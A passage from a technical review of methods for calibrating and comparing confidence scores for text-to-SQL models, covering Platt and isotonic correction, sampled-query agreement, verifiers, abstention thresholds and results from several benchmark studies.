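3. Use the remaining queries to fit a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities of being correct.
4. Apply the finished curve to the test queries, and measure ECE, the signed gap and the Brier score there.

The labelled queries should not answer questions from the SQL model's training data. A fine-tuned model is more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so including them would make the corrected scores too high.

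### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

**Platt scaling** fits a curve with two weights, w₀ and w₁:

corrected score = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ × logit(s))

Here logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches scores between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) reverses it. With w₀ = 1.5 and w₁ = 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

| Raw score | Logit | 1.5 + 0.5 × logit | Corrected score |
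|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.19 | 0.90 |

The constant w₀ raises or lowers all the scores. The slope w₁ pulls them together if it is between 0 and 1 and pushes them apart if it is above 1. The fitting software finds the two weights that make the observed labels most probable. As long as w₁ is positive, the queries keep their order, so AUROC does not change.

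**Temperature scaling** is the special case with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1/τ, where τ is a fitted number unrelated to the temperature that controls random sampling. With only one weight, this method cannot move a score across 0.5. A raw score of 0.2 stays below 0.5 however large τ is, even if 69% of such queries are correct. Temperature scaling is therefore a poor choice for the product of token probabilities, which can be far too low for a model that is usually right.

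The corrected score also depends on whether the curve uses the raw score or its logit. Ramachandran and Sarawagi use the raw score. Products of 0.001 and 0.000001 then get almost the same corrected score because both are close to zero. Their logits are −6.9 and −13.8, so a curve based on logits can give them different corrected scores.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. It fits the non-decreasing step function that minimizes squared error against the labels. Suppose four groups of 50 queries have raw scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and 30%, 50%, 44% and 80% of them are correct. The third share is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their average, 0.47. The corrected scores are 0.30, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.80. Merging creates ties, so unlike Platt scaling, isotonic regression can change AUROC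 slightly.

Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling because it is more flexible. Platt scaling uses all the labelled queries to fit its two weights, while isotonic regression estimates each step only from the queries on that step. If about 70% of a model's queries are correct, 100 labelled queries estimate that share with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and 1,000 reduce the error to 1.4. But if isotonic regression divides those 1,000 queries into ten equal steps, each step's estimate rests on only 100. A few hundred labels are a reasonable minimum for Platt scaling, and a thousand or more for isotonic regression.

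The two methods often give similar results. Ramachandran and Sarawagi applied both to the product of token probabilities and found that the resulting ECEs differed by at most 0.01 in all eight combinations of benchmark and scoring model. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* compared the methods on mathematics questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. Isotonic regression had the lower ECE in four of six comparisons covering the joint probability of the answer and a true/false check, but the 95% intervals overlapped in all six.

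### What Platt scaling achieved

Liu and colleagues fitted Platt curves to the products of token probabilities from T5-3B and two Llama models. For fitting, they used the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set and 1,000 random questions from BIRD's training set. They tested the curves on the test sets described earlier, which contain none of the same databases.

| Model and benchmark | Raw ECE | Corrected ECE | Raw Brier | Corrected Brier | Brier of a constant score |
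|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, Spider | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.189 | 0.166 | 0.19 |
| Llama 8B, Spider | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.358 | 0.173 | 0.19 |
| Llama 8B, BIRD | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.230 |
| Llama 70B, BIRD | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.287 | 0.232 | 0.249 |

The last column uses the model's accuracy as a constant score for every query. Before correction, all three Llama results were worse than the constant score's, and T5's was about the same. After correction, all four were better than the constant score's, but only by about 0.02. Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error but left the ranking as weak as before. For Llama 8B on Spider, AUROC stayed at 0.712.

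The correction also changed which model looked better calibrated. On Spider, T5's raw ECE was less than half of Llama's, but after correction Llama's was slightly lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should correct the scores before comparing models' calibration.

The corrected scores bunched together. About two thirds of T5's scores on Spider fell between 0.8 and 0.9, and most of Llama 8B's scores on BIRD were near 0.3. Calibration has this effect when a ranking is weak, because the evidence seldom justifies a score far from the model's average accuracy. A team running only queries that scored at least 0.9 would get very few answers from such a system.

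The overall ECE can also be low when the ECE within groups of questions is higher. T5's corrected ECE on Spider was 0.062 overall, but 0.126 on easy questions and 0.155 on extra hard ones. The model was right on 92% of the easy questions and 53% of the extra hard ones, so scores bunched around 0.8 were mostly too low for the easy questions and too high for the extra hard ones. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall ECE.

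One possible remedy is to fit a separate curve to each cluster of similar examples. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) does this for code revision, arguing that a single Platt curve assumes uniform calibration errors across a task. For SQL, the clusters could be simple queries and queries with several joins. But each curve would have fewer labels to fit, and the study did not test SQL.

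### Adding clause frequencies

To improve the ranking, a correction needs more information than one score. Liu and colleagues take it from other queries that the model writes for the same question. If most of these queries have the same tables but different conditions, the condition is probably the doubtful part. Their method has four steps:

1. **Generate twenty queries.** These are the queries described earlier, ten from random sampling and ten from beam search. The most probable one is the answer.
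2. **Parse them.** A standard SQL parser splits each query into nine parts: `DISTINCT`, `SELECT`, `FROM`, `ON`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `HAVING`, `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`. An absent part counts as "none". If a query combines two `SELECT` statements with `UNION`, `INTERSECT` or `EXCEPT`, the method parses both halves and matches them with the halves of the other query in whichever order agrees better.
3. **Count matches.** For each part of the answer, the method computes the share of sampled queries in which that part is the same. This share is the sub-clause frequency.
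4. **Combine the frequencies.** Multivariate Platt scaling extends the two-weight curve to many signals: sigmoid(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ).

Suppose the answer is the faulty query that looks for "Adam" anywhere in an author's name. The ten random samples might agree with it like this:

| Part of the answer | Samples with the same part | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*)` | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| `FROM author` | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
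| `WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'` | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| No `GROUP BY` | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

The two samples that differ in the `SELECT` clause may just use `COUNT(author_id)`, which is harmless, while the four that differ in the `WHERE` clause may have the right condition, `'Adam%'`. Separate weights let the curve treat these disagreements differently if one kind predicts errors better in labelled queries. In a real case from Spider, a clause that wrongly selected `shipment_id` instead of `invoice_number` had a frequency of only 0.15.

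Each group of ten samples provides 20 signals: nine frequencies for each half of the query, one for the operator that joins the halves, and the product of those 19. The log of the token-probability product brings the total to 41.

| Model and benchmark | ECE, Platt | ECE, with frequencies | AUROC, Platt | AUROC, with frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, Spider | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.720 | 0.779 |
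| Llama 8B, Spider | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| Llama 8B, BIRD | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Llama 70B, BIRD | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.665 | 0.717 |

On these test sets, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.02 to 0.03, so there is little measurable error in three of the four new values. On BIRD, both models' Brier scores fell to 0.035 below that of a constant score, twice the improvement from ordinary Platt scaling. The method did not fix the errors within groups, and T5's ECE was still 0.135 on extra hard questions.

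The queries on which the two corrections disagree most show where the gain comes from. For Llama 70B on BIRD, Liu and colleagues took the 10% of queries whose scores the frequencies raised most. Their average score was 0.51 with ordinary Platt scaling and 0.75 with the new method, and 77% of them were correct. For the 10% whose scores fell most, the averages were 0.52 and 0.26, and 36% were correct. The new scores were closer to the share of correct queries in both groups, although they were too low in the second.

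It is less clear that the gain comes from splitting queries into clauses. Liu and colleagues did not test a simpler measure, the share of samples that match the whole answer, so some or all of the gain may come from agreement between samples in general. They also suggest that the number of labelled queries should grow with the square of the number of signals. For 41 signals, that could mean about 1,700 queries, and they had roughly 1,000. However, the software's default settings keep the weights small, which may have prevented overfitting.

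The extra queries also take computing time. Ten random samples took 50–70% less time than one beam search. For the Llama models, random samples alone were nearly enough, with an AUROC of 0.751 on Spider, and 0.731 and 0.720 on BIRD. T5 gained almost nothing from random samples (AUROC 0.723) and needed beam search.

### Correcting other scores

Liu and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to three other scores for Llama 8B's queries on Spider: perplexity, a self-check based on the model's probability that the query is correct, and the confidence the model states in words or numbers.

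| Score before correction | Corrected ECE | Corrected Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.044 | 0.173 | 0.712 |
| Self-check | 0.027 | 0.177 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 0.022 | 0.185 | 0.613 |
| Stated confidence | 0.034 | 0.190 | 0.564 |

After Platt scaling, ECE is little help in choosing a score, and AUROC and the Brier score are better guides. The researchers describe the results as similar except for stated confidence, which is true of ECE. But a team that chose by ECE would pick perplexity, whose AUROC is 0.10 lower than the product's. Stated confidence also has a low ECE, but its Brier score is about as high as a constant prediction would get.

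### Labels from the same database or from others

A company that installs a text-to-SQL system can label some queries on its own database and fit a correction curve to them, or it can use a curve fitted elsewhere. Ramachandran and Sarawagi compared these options for the product of token probabilities, with Llama 70B as the scoring model. They accepted a query if its corrected score reached a threshold. Recall is the share of correct queries that the system accepts, and precision is the share of accepted queries that are correct.

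| Benchmark | Threshold | Recall, same database | Recall, other databases | Precision, same database | Precision, other databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 0.9 | 57.3% | 41.0% | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Spider | 0.8 | 66.2% | 66.7% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| Spider | 0.7 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| BIRD | 0.9 | 8.7% | 2.8% | 65.1% | 72.8% |
| BIRD | 0.8 | 11.1% | 6.9% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| BIRD | 0.7 | 17.9% | 12.1% | 60.4% | 65.4% |

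At a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts many more correct queries when the curve that corrects its scores is fitted on labels from the same database rather than from other databases. On BIRD, the system accepted only about 1% of all queries when the curve was fitted on other databases.

Ramachandran and Sarawagi conclude that labels from the same database work better for correcting the scores. The case for this is weakened by the fact that, even with those labels, only 65% of the BIRD queries that scored at least 0.9 were correct, so the highest corrected scores were still far too high.

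Their results for individual databases are mixed as well. With labels from the same database, the Brier score improved on 15 of the 31 databases, got worse on 15 and stayed the same on one. It improved from 0.292 to 0.212 on `world_1` but worsened from 0.204 to 0.331 on a database about real estate. A likely reason is that one database supplies too few labels, since the Spider databases have only 52 questions each on average. The averages are also calculated differently, because the figures for labels from the same database are means over databases, while those for labels from other databases appear to pool all queries. Taking means for both gives a recall of 42.1% on Spider and 2.4% on BIRD with labels from other databases, so the gap in recall remains.

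The test also put curves from other databases at a disadvantage. The researchers fitted each one on only a fifth of the databases, about four for Spider and two for BIRD, so it probably reflects the peculiarities of those few databases. With these curves, the product's ECE on Spider was 0.10 to 0.12. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on all the databases in Spider's development set and got ECEs of 0.044 and 0.062 on new databases, though the studies differ in other ways.

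A curve that corrects scores well on average can still fail on individual databases. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one database and 60% on another, and its corrected scores average 0.75 on both. The scores are on average 15 points too low on the first and 15 points too high on the second, so the signed gap averages zero across the two databases.

This helps to explain why Jiamiao Liu and colleagues found that thresholds transferred well. They chose thresholds for a 10% risk on nine Spider-Realistic databases and measured the risk on the other ten, using Spider's own labels for both. Averaged over 200 splits, the risk was between 8.9% and 11.0% for their four models. With five other scores, including two based on token probabilities, it stayed within 1.7 points of the target. These figures are averages over ten databases at a time, so they do not show the risk on any single database.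 Richardson found that models trained to judge queries also got worse on new databases.

### Three kinds of model under four kinds of change

Oleg Somov and Elena Tutubalina tested both correction and rejection in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*. They fine-tuned T5 in two sizes and Llama 3 8B in two ways, once by changing all its weights and once by training a small set of added weights (LoRA). Their fifth system, DAIL-SQL, gave GPT-4 five similar questions with their queries as examples.

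The score was the highest token entropy for T5 and Llama, and the mean logprob for GPT-4. *TrustSQL* (2024) had used the same kind of entropy score with T5-3B, and noted that a system needs a calibrated threshold to use this score to abstain.

The researchers tested four kinds of change between the training questions and the test questions:

- **New databases.** None of the test databases appeared in training.
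- **New query structures.** The databases were familiar, but the test queries combined SQL elements in ways that did not occur in training.
- **Longer queries.** The models trained on short queries and had to write long ones.
- **Unanswerable questions.** The test set contained questions about hospital records that the database could not answer.

The first three used PAUQ, a cleaned version of Spider. Spider has 1,665 reference queries that return nothing, and PAUQ has 231. When a reference query returns nothing, a wrong query that also returns nothing would count as correct. The hospital questions came from the EHRSQL dataset.

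Somov and Tutubalina randomly split each test set and fitted the corrections on one part, so the fitting used labels from the changed conditions. The study shows how well token scores work when a SQL model is given unfamiliar questions, but not whether a correction fitted on old questions still works on new ones.

The table shows Brier scores averaged over the four tests. "Before" means the researchers only stretched the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated from the accuracies they report.

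| Model | Before | Platt | Isotonic | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.21 |
| T5-3B | 0.170 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, all weights | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.199 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.239 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.19 |

Isotonic regression beat Platt scaling for every model, though the difference was tiny for T5. After correction, both T5 models had about half the Brier score of a constant prediction, so their entropy scores separated correct from wrong queries well. The LoRA version of Llama was hardly better than a constant prediction. GPT-4 used a different kind of score from the other models, so its result does not show how its entropy would have performed.

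The averages also don't show how much calibration differed between the tests. Even after isotonic regression, the scores were well calibrated only on the hospital questions, and were poorly calibrated for new databases, new structures and longer queries.

The researchers then let the systems reject queries. They compared a simple threshold, logistic regression and a Gaussian mixture, which fits two bell curves to the scores, one for correct queries and one for wrong ones. Averaged over all models and tests, the mixture caught 80% of the wrong queries and the other methods caught 87%, but the mixture kept more of the correct ones. The systems answered about 61% of all questions correctly before rejection, compared with 25% after rejection with the mixture and 14% to 15% with the other methods.

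These are the results for T5-3B with the mixture. The last two columns follow from the reported figures:

| Test | Answered correctly, before | Answered correctly, after | Wrong queries caught | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New databases | 70.9% | 26.5% | 81.6% | 29% | 17% |
| New structures | 73.8% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 26% | 20% |
| Longer queries | 28.2% | 11.2% | 85.2% | 72% | 49% |
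| Hospital questions | 71.2% | 62.6% | 91.9% | 29% | 4% |

On new databases, the system rejected more than half of its correct answers, and one in six of the answers it kept was still wrong. The results were worse for GPT-4, where rejection cut correct answers from 76.5% of questions to 18.8% on new databases and from 86.0% to 1.4% on new structures. Some of these results are also unstable. For T5-3B on new databases, the share left after rejection had a standard deviation of 16 points over three training runs.

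The hospital results look much better partly because the unanswerable questions made errors easier to find. When no column fits the question, a model divides its probability among several poor candidates, so the entropy is high. But if two columns are plausible, the model can give the wrong one a probability of 0.95, and the entropy is low even though the query is wrong. T5-3B was a partial exception because its score also caught many wrong queries for answerable questions.

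Among T5's wrong queries, the score had no clear relationship with query length or the number of tables and columns, although the researchers had expected the more complex ones to be easier to catch. So a high rejection rate for unanswerable questions isn't evidence that the score will catch mistakes in long queries.

### Choosing a threshold

With calibrated scores, the threshold can follow from the cost of an error. Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as five human reviews. Running a query with a probability p of being correct has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p) reviews, while asking a person costs one review. Running the query is cheaper when p is above 0.8. In general, the threshold is

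1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong answer)

A team with a maximum error rate in mind doesn't need this calculation or calibrated scores. It can choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit on its labelled queries, then check that the threshold also meets it on other labelled queries.

The model's accuracy limits how many answers can survive. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of questions that any system must decline. If μ is the model's error rate and α is the highest acceptable risk, this share is

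(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A system reaches the limit only if its score ranks every correct query above every wrong one. It can then answer with all the correct queries and add wrong ones until a share α of its answers are wrong. Llama 8B was wrong on 64% of its BIRD questions, so to keep the risk at 10% it would have to decline at least 60% of all the questions.

Real scores are far from this limit. Richardson's queries were correct 45.1% of the time. The table shows the most questions that could be answered using a perfect score, alongside the results of Richardson's best combined score, which included verdicts from models that checked the queries.

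| Highest acceptable risk | A perfect score could answer | The combined score answered | Risk on the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 64% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 75% | 58% | 38% |

Agreement between sampled queries gave no usable threshold at these levels, because even the queries with the highest agreement were wrong too often.

When few answers remain, their error rate is also hard to measure. In the first row, the test half has 400 questions, so 9% is 36 answers, and a risk of 14% means five were wrong. The 95% interval for the true risk runs from about 5% to 30%, so these data cannot confirm that it is below 20%.

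*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a general bound for this problem. With n surviving answers, the chance that the measured risk is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). By this bound, 738 surviving answers are needed to be 95% confident that the measured risk is within five percentage points of the true risk. The bound is conservative, and about 185 would be enough for a true risk near 14%. But if only 9% of answers survive, getting 185 takes about 2,000 labelled queries.

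### When to refit

A curve applies only to the system that produced its scores. It needs to be refitted, or at least retested, whenever the team changes the model, prompt, pooling rule or sampling settings, or turns reasoning on. The same is true when the system gets a new database or users start asking different kinds of questions.

A small regular audit can detect such a change. Suppose the last 100 audited answers have an average corrected score of 0.85, but only 74 are correct. If the scores were still calibrated, the share correct would typically differ from 85% by about 3.6 points, so a gap of 11 points is strong evidence that the curve no longer fits. The audit should include some queries that the system declined, because otherwise it cannot detect when the scores have become too low and the system is rejecting correct answers.

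When there are few new labels, the safest change is to keep the slope and refit only the constant, w₀, because the constant seems to vary more between datasets. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, the fitted slope for Llama 8B's true/false check was between 0.53 and 0.57 on all three sets of mathematics questions, but the constant ranged from −1.74 to 0.48, enough to change the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about nine. If SQL scores behave the same way, about a hundred labels from the new database would correct most of the error in the average score.

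Without new labels, an estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data could at least reveal a problem. *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) trains such an estimator, FusionSQL, on measures of how the new questions differ from the SQL model's training data. In most cases, its estimates were closer to the true accuracy than those of methods based on the model's confidence. This is expected if confidence stays high on unfamiliar databases while accuracy falls.

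Thresholds need the same checks as curves. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another, in tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. The thresholds missed the target risk in 14 of 16 cases, and the model's error rate on the new data was above the target in all 16. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help with these sudden changes of dataset. When the data changed gradually, it reduced the share of missed targets from 60% to 4%, but someone has to check whether each answer was right.

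## Comparing token probabilities with other signs of correctness

Even after correction, token probabilities give some wrong queries high scores. A system can also look for signs of error in other queries the model writes for the same question, the database's response, a second model's assessment of the query, or the first model's internal activity. Token probabilities are worth adding to these signals only if they reveal errors that the others miss.

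### What each signal can see

| Signal | What it is based on | Errors it misses | Extra work | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write this text | Wrong choices that the model strongly favours | Almost none | Logprobs |
| Agreement of texts | Several queries sampled for one question | Mistakes that most samples repeat | Writing more queries | Any model |
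| Agreement of results | The rows those queries return | The same, plus accidental matches | Writing and running more queries | Any model and the database |
| Whether the query runs | The database's response | Any valid query with the wrong meaning | One run | The database |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | Misreadings that the model doesn't notice | A few tokens | Any model |
| Verifier's verdict | The question, the schema and the finished query | Mistakes that the verifier shares | One call to a model | Any model |
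| Internal activations | Numbers computed inside the model as it writes | Errors unlike those in the training data | A small classifier | The model's weights and labelled data |

Agreement between samples, also called self-consistency, is closely related to token probabilities. If a model has a 0.45 probability of writing a certain query, that exact text will make up about 45% of a large sample drawn at a temperature of 1. The share of samples with the same text is therefore a rough estimate of the product of that text's token probabilities. If samples are grouped by the rows they return, each group's share estimates the total probability of all texts that return those rows. In the earlier example with three correct versions of the Adam query, their combined share would be about 0.95, although the most likely text has a probability of 0.45.

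Token probability and agreement between samples both fail as signs of correctness when the model makes the same mistake in most samples. If it writes `'%Adam%'` in nine out of ten samples, the wrong query has a high probability and high agreement. A verifier is more likely to detect the error because it can compare the finished condition with the question.

No signal in the table reliably reveals a fact that is missing from the prompt. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) give the example of a user who asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query filters on the location column and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the site codes.

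### Richardson's comparison on 800 BIRD questions

Richardson compared most of these signals in July 2026. GPT-4o-mini generated eight queries for each question at a temperature of 0.7, with the schema and BIRD's evidence sentence in the prompt. Richardson scored the query that appeared most often, which was correct for 45.1% of the questions. Of the three verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o output YES or NO, and their score was the probability of YES. Claude Sonnet 4.6 output a probability from 0 to 100 instead.

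| Signal | AUROC | Difference from textual agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.500 | |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 | |
| Agreement of results | 0.613 | |
| Agreement of query structure | 0.619 | |
| Mean log-probability | 0.669 | −0.006 (−0.028 to +0.017) |
| Agreement of texts | 0.675 | |
| Verifier: GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 | +0.049 (+0.004 to +0.090) |
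| Verifier: GPT-4o | 0.770 | +0.095 (+0.053 to +0.138) |
| Verifier: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 | +0.101 (+0.060 to +0.141) |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 | |

The mean log-probability ranked queries about as well as textual agreement, which requires generating seven extra queries. All three verifiers did better than both. Combining GPT-4o with Claude added 0.052 to GPT-4o's AUROC, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.073. The correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.43, so they often made different mistakes.

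The combined score also had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.319 for GPT-4o and 0.210 for Claude. This comparison favours the combined score, because Richardson fitted it to labelled queries and left the other two scores raw. Platt scaling would probably have removed most of the calibration error in those two scores.

The GPT verifiers also relied on token probabilities, since their score was the probability of the token YES. An OpenAI verifier that stated a number instead reached 0.709. This is 0.034 above textual agreement, but the difference could be due to chance, since the intervals for the other verifiers are about ±0.04. As of late 2026, many of the strongest models don't return token probabilities, so they would have to state a number when used as verifiers.

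Much of the smallest verifier's advantage came from BIRD's evidence sentences. It scored 0.692 when given only the question and the query. Adding the schema barely changed the score (0.688), and adding the evidence raised it to 0.724. A company without such notes might therefore gain little from a small verifier.

The verifiers' lead was smaller in some of the other tests. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.677 as a verifier, compared with 0.641 for textual agreement. On 490 Spider questions that involved several tables, GPT-4o scored 0.712 and textual agreement scored 0.618. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.669 on those questions, but the interval for its lead over textual agreement included zero.

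Stated confidence was a poor indicator of correctness after self-correction. Richardson asked GPT-4o-mini to review each query, revise it if necessary and report its confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, but the stated confidence averaged 0.97 and had an AUROC of 0.637.

### Wrong queries on which the samples agree

Agreement is least useful when all the samples contain the same mistake. Richardson divided the questions into 225 whose reference query used arithmetic, a nested query, a `CASE` expression or `GROUP BY`, and 575 simpler ones. Textual agreement had an AUROC of 0.690 on the first group and 0.638 on the simpler one, where the model often gave the same wrong query in every sample. GPT-4o, used as a verifier, had an AUROC of 0.763 on the first group and 0.755 on the simpler one.

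Token probabilities could help to rank queries that appear in every sample, since these all get the same agreement score. For example, a query with a probability of 0.85 and another with 0.99 can both appear in all eight samples. Richardson reports that log-probability helped in this way in earlier experiments with single tables. On BIRD, log-probability ranked queries no better overall than textual agreement did.

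The kind of SQL that a question needs also affects both accuracy and the signals:

| Feature of the reference query | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC, textual agreement | AUROC, GPT-4o verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 137 | 27.7% | 0.716 | 0.813 |
| Nested query | 50 | 28.0% | 0.804 | 0.819 |
| `CASE` expression | 63 | 28.6% | 0.666 | 0.728 |
| `GROUP BY` | 69 | 29.0% | 0.651 | 0.609 |
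| `DISTINCT` | 123 | 31.7% | 0.584 | 0.639 |
| `ORDER BY` | 163 | 33.1% | 0.645 | 0.678 |
| Several tables | 636 | 44.1% | 0.674 | 0.779 |
| Aggregate, such as a sum or count | 350 | 45.1% | 0.735 | 0.773 |

The number of joins made little difference to accuracy, which was 48% without joins and 45% with three or more. Errors were more common when the query had to calculate a ratio, apply conditional logic or sort rows. Checking whether the tables and columns resembled the question therefore helped little, because a model can choose all the right columns and still divide by the wrong total.

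The verifier did worse than agreement only on `GROUP BY` questions. About 20 of the 69 queries for these questions were correct, so each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction, and the result may not hold on other questions. The low figures for `DISTINCT` may be partly due to faulty labels, since BIRD's annotators sometimes left `DISTINCT` out of queries that needed it.

### Trained verifiers and internal activations

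A smaller model trained to recognise wrong queries could be cheaper to run than GPT-4o. Richardson trained several on 6,400 labelled queries and tested them on both databases in the training data and unseen ones. The results for unseen databases are AUROCs calculated separately for each database and then averaged.

| Verifier | Familiar databases | Unseen databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using text embeddings, log-probability and agreement | 0.768 | 0.661 |
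| ModernBERT, a small text classifier | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o without training | | 0.710 |

The trained verifiers did worse on unseen databases, but the drop was probably smaller than the table suggests. GPT-4o, which was not trained on any of these databases, had an AUROC of 0.770 when Richardson pooled all the questions but 0.710 when he averaged over databases. Pooling can raise a verifier's score if it recognises which databases are harder. If the results for familiar databases are pooled, as seems likely, about 0.06 of the drop could come from averaging instead of pooling.

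Training on 28 databases instead of 8 raised the smaller Qwen model's result on unseen databases from 0.659 to 0.682. Teaching the model to write out its reasons made its result worse. Richardson concludes that none of his attempts closed the gap with GPT-4o. However, a verifier trained on BIRD and tested on Spider reached 0.713, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.712 in the main Spider test.

On familiar databases, the classifier in the first row was more useful than GPT-4o for deciding when to abstain. With a target risk of 20%, it answered 21% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 1% for self-consistency. Log-probability was one of its inputs, but Richardson doesn't report how much it contributed. He also calculated a stricter guarantee for the score that combined all his signals, but he could guarantee only a risk of at most 40%, with 16% of the questions answered.

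Another approach is to train a classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes before the model chooses a token. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, applied it to schema linking, the step that selects the tables and columns a query needs. Their fine-tuned DeepSeek 7B model gave its tokens probabilities near 1 whether its selections were right or wrong. Classifiers trained on the activations still detected the tokens where an answer went wrong, with an average AUROC of about 0.97 on BIRD.

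This let the system stop when it was likely to make a mistake. Without abstention, the model selected exactly the right tables for 79.7% of BIRD questions. With abstention, it answered 68.1% of the questions and was right on 98.9% of those, but it declined 12.8% of all questions unnecessarily. The 0.97 measures errors at single tokens in a list of names, not whether a finished SQL query is correct, so it is not comparable with Richardson's results. The method needs the model's weights, and Chen and colleagues assumed that new questions would resemble the training questions.

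### Is there a ceiling near 0.68?

Richardson argues that signals other than verification reach a ceiling of about 0.68, but his evidence on token probabilities is narrow. He scored only the mean log-probability, on queries from a single model. He did not try the product of the token probabilities or a score that gives more weight to the tokens that matter. He tested agreement and verification again on a second model, but it was also a small OpenAI model.

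The textual agreement result gives some idea of how the product of the token probabilities would have done, because both depend on the probability of the exact text. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of that probability, and the temperature of 0.7 changes it, so the product might have scored somewhat above 0.675. In the BIRD tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the product scored close to this, and adding clause frequencies raised AUROC above 0.71 without a verifier.

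Entezari Maleki and colleagues report much higher results for the SQL-aware mean on BIRD, but those results also used information from running the queries. In all three studies, published results on BIRD were below 0.70 when the score used only the model's own token probabilities.

Faulty labels can create part of such a ceiling. Suppose half of a model's queries are correct, and the labels are wrong for a random 10% of the correct queries and a random 10% of the incorrect ones. Every AUROC then moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5. A true AUROC of 0.84 would be measured as 0.77, and a perfect AUROC of 1 as 0.90.

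Venkat and Anjali's results show that the choice of labels alone can have a large effect on a signal's AUROC. They sampled five answers per question from GPT-5.1 and measured how often the results agreed with the answer shown to the user. On 983 Spider questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.639 with execution-match labels and 0.749 when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers against the reference. GPT-5.4's labels are not necessarily better, since people have checked only ten of the Spider answers.

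### Likelihood against agreement on Spider-Realistic

Agreement can also do much better than 0.68. Jiamiao Liu and colleagues compared it with likelihood on the sampled queries from their abstention experiment. They computed agreement from query results, once on Spider's own database and once on every database in the test suite. The likelihood score in the table below is the mean logprob per token, averaged over all the sampled queries.

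| Model | Labels | Likelihood | Agreement on Spider's own database | Agreement on the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | Spider's own | 0.711 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | Test suite | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | Spider's own | 0.740 | 0.838 | 0.810 |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | Test suite | 0.681 | 0.754 | 0.828 |
| OmniSQL-32B | Spider's own | 0.651 | 0.834 | 0.780 |
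| OmniSQL-32B | Test suite | 0.657 | 0.782 | 0.850 |
| XiYanSQL-32B | Spider's own | 0.704 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| XiYanSQL-32B | Test suite | 0.719 | 0.653 | 0.744 |

Agreement beat likelihood by a wide margin for three of the models. For XiYanSQL, likelihood beat agreement measured on Spider's own database, by about 0.04 with that database's labels and about 0.07 with test-suite labels. Agreement measured on the test suite beat likelihood by only about 0.02 with test-suite labels.

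XiYanSQL may differ because its samples agree so often. In a pilot on 500 ordinary Spider questions, all 20 samples returned the same result for 465 of them. Agreement gives those questions the same score, so it can't rank them, but likelihood can.

The researchers in this study calculated likelihood scores by taking the average or the highest value across the sampled queries, divided by query length in both cases. These scores therefore don't measure the probability of the answer itself. The researchers did not test the product of the token probabilities, which did much better than length-adjusted scores on Spider in other studies. Agreement's lead over the best available token score may be smaller than it appears in the table.

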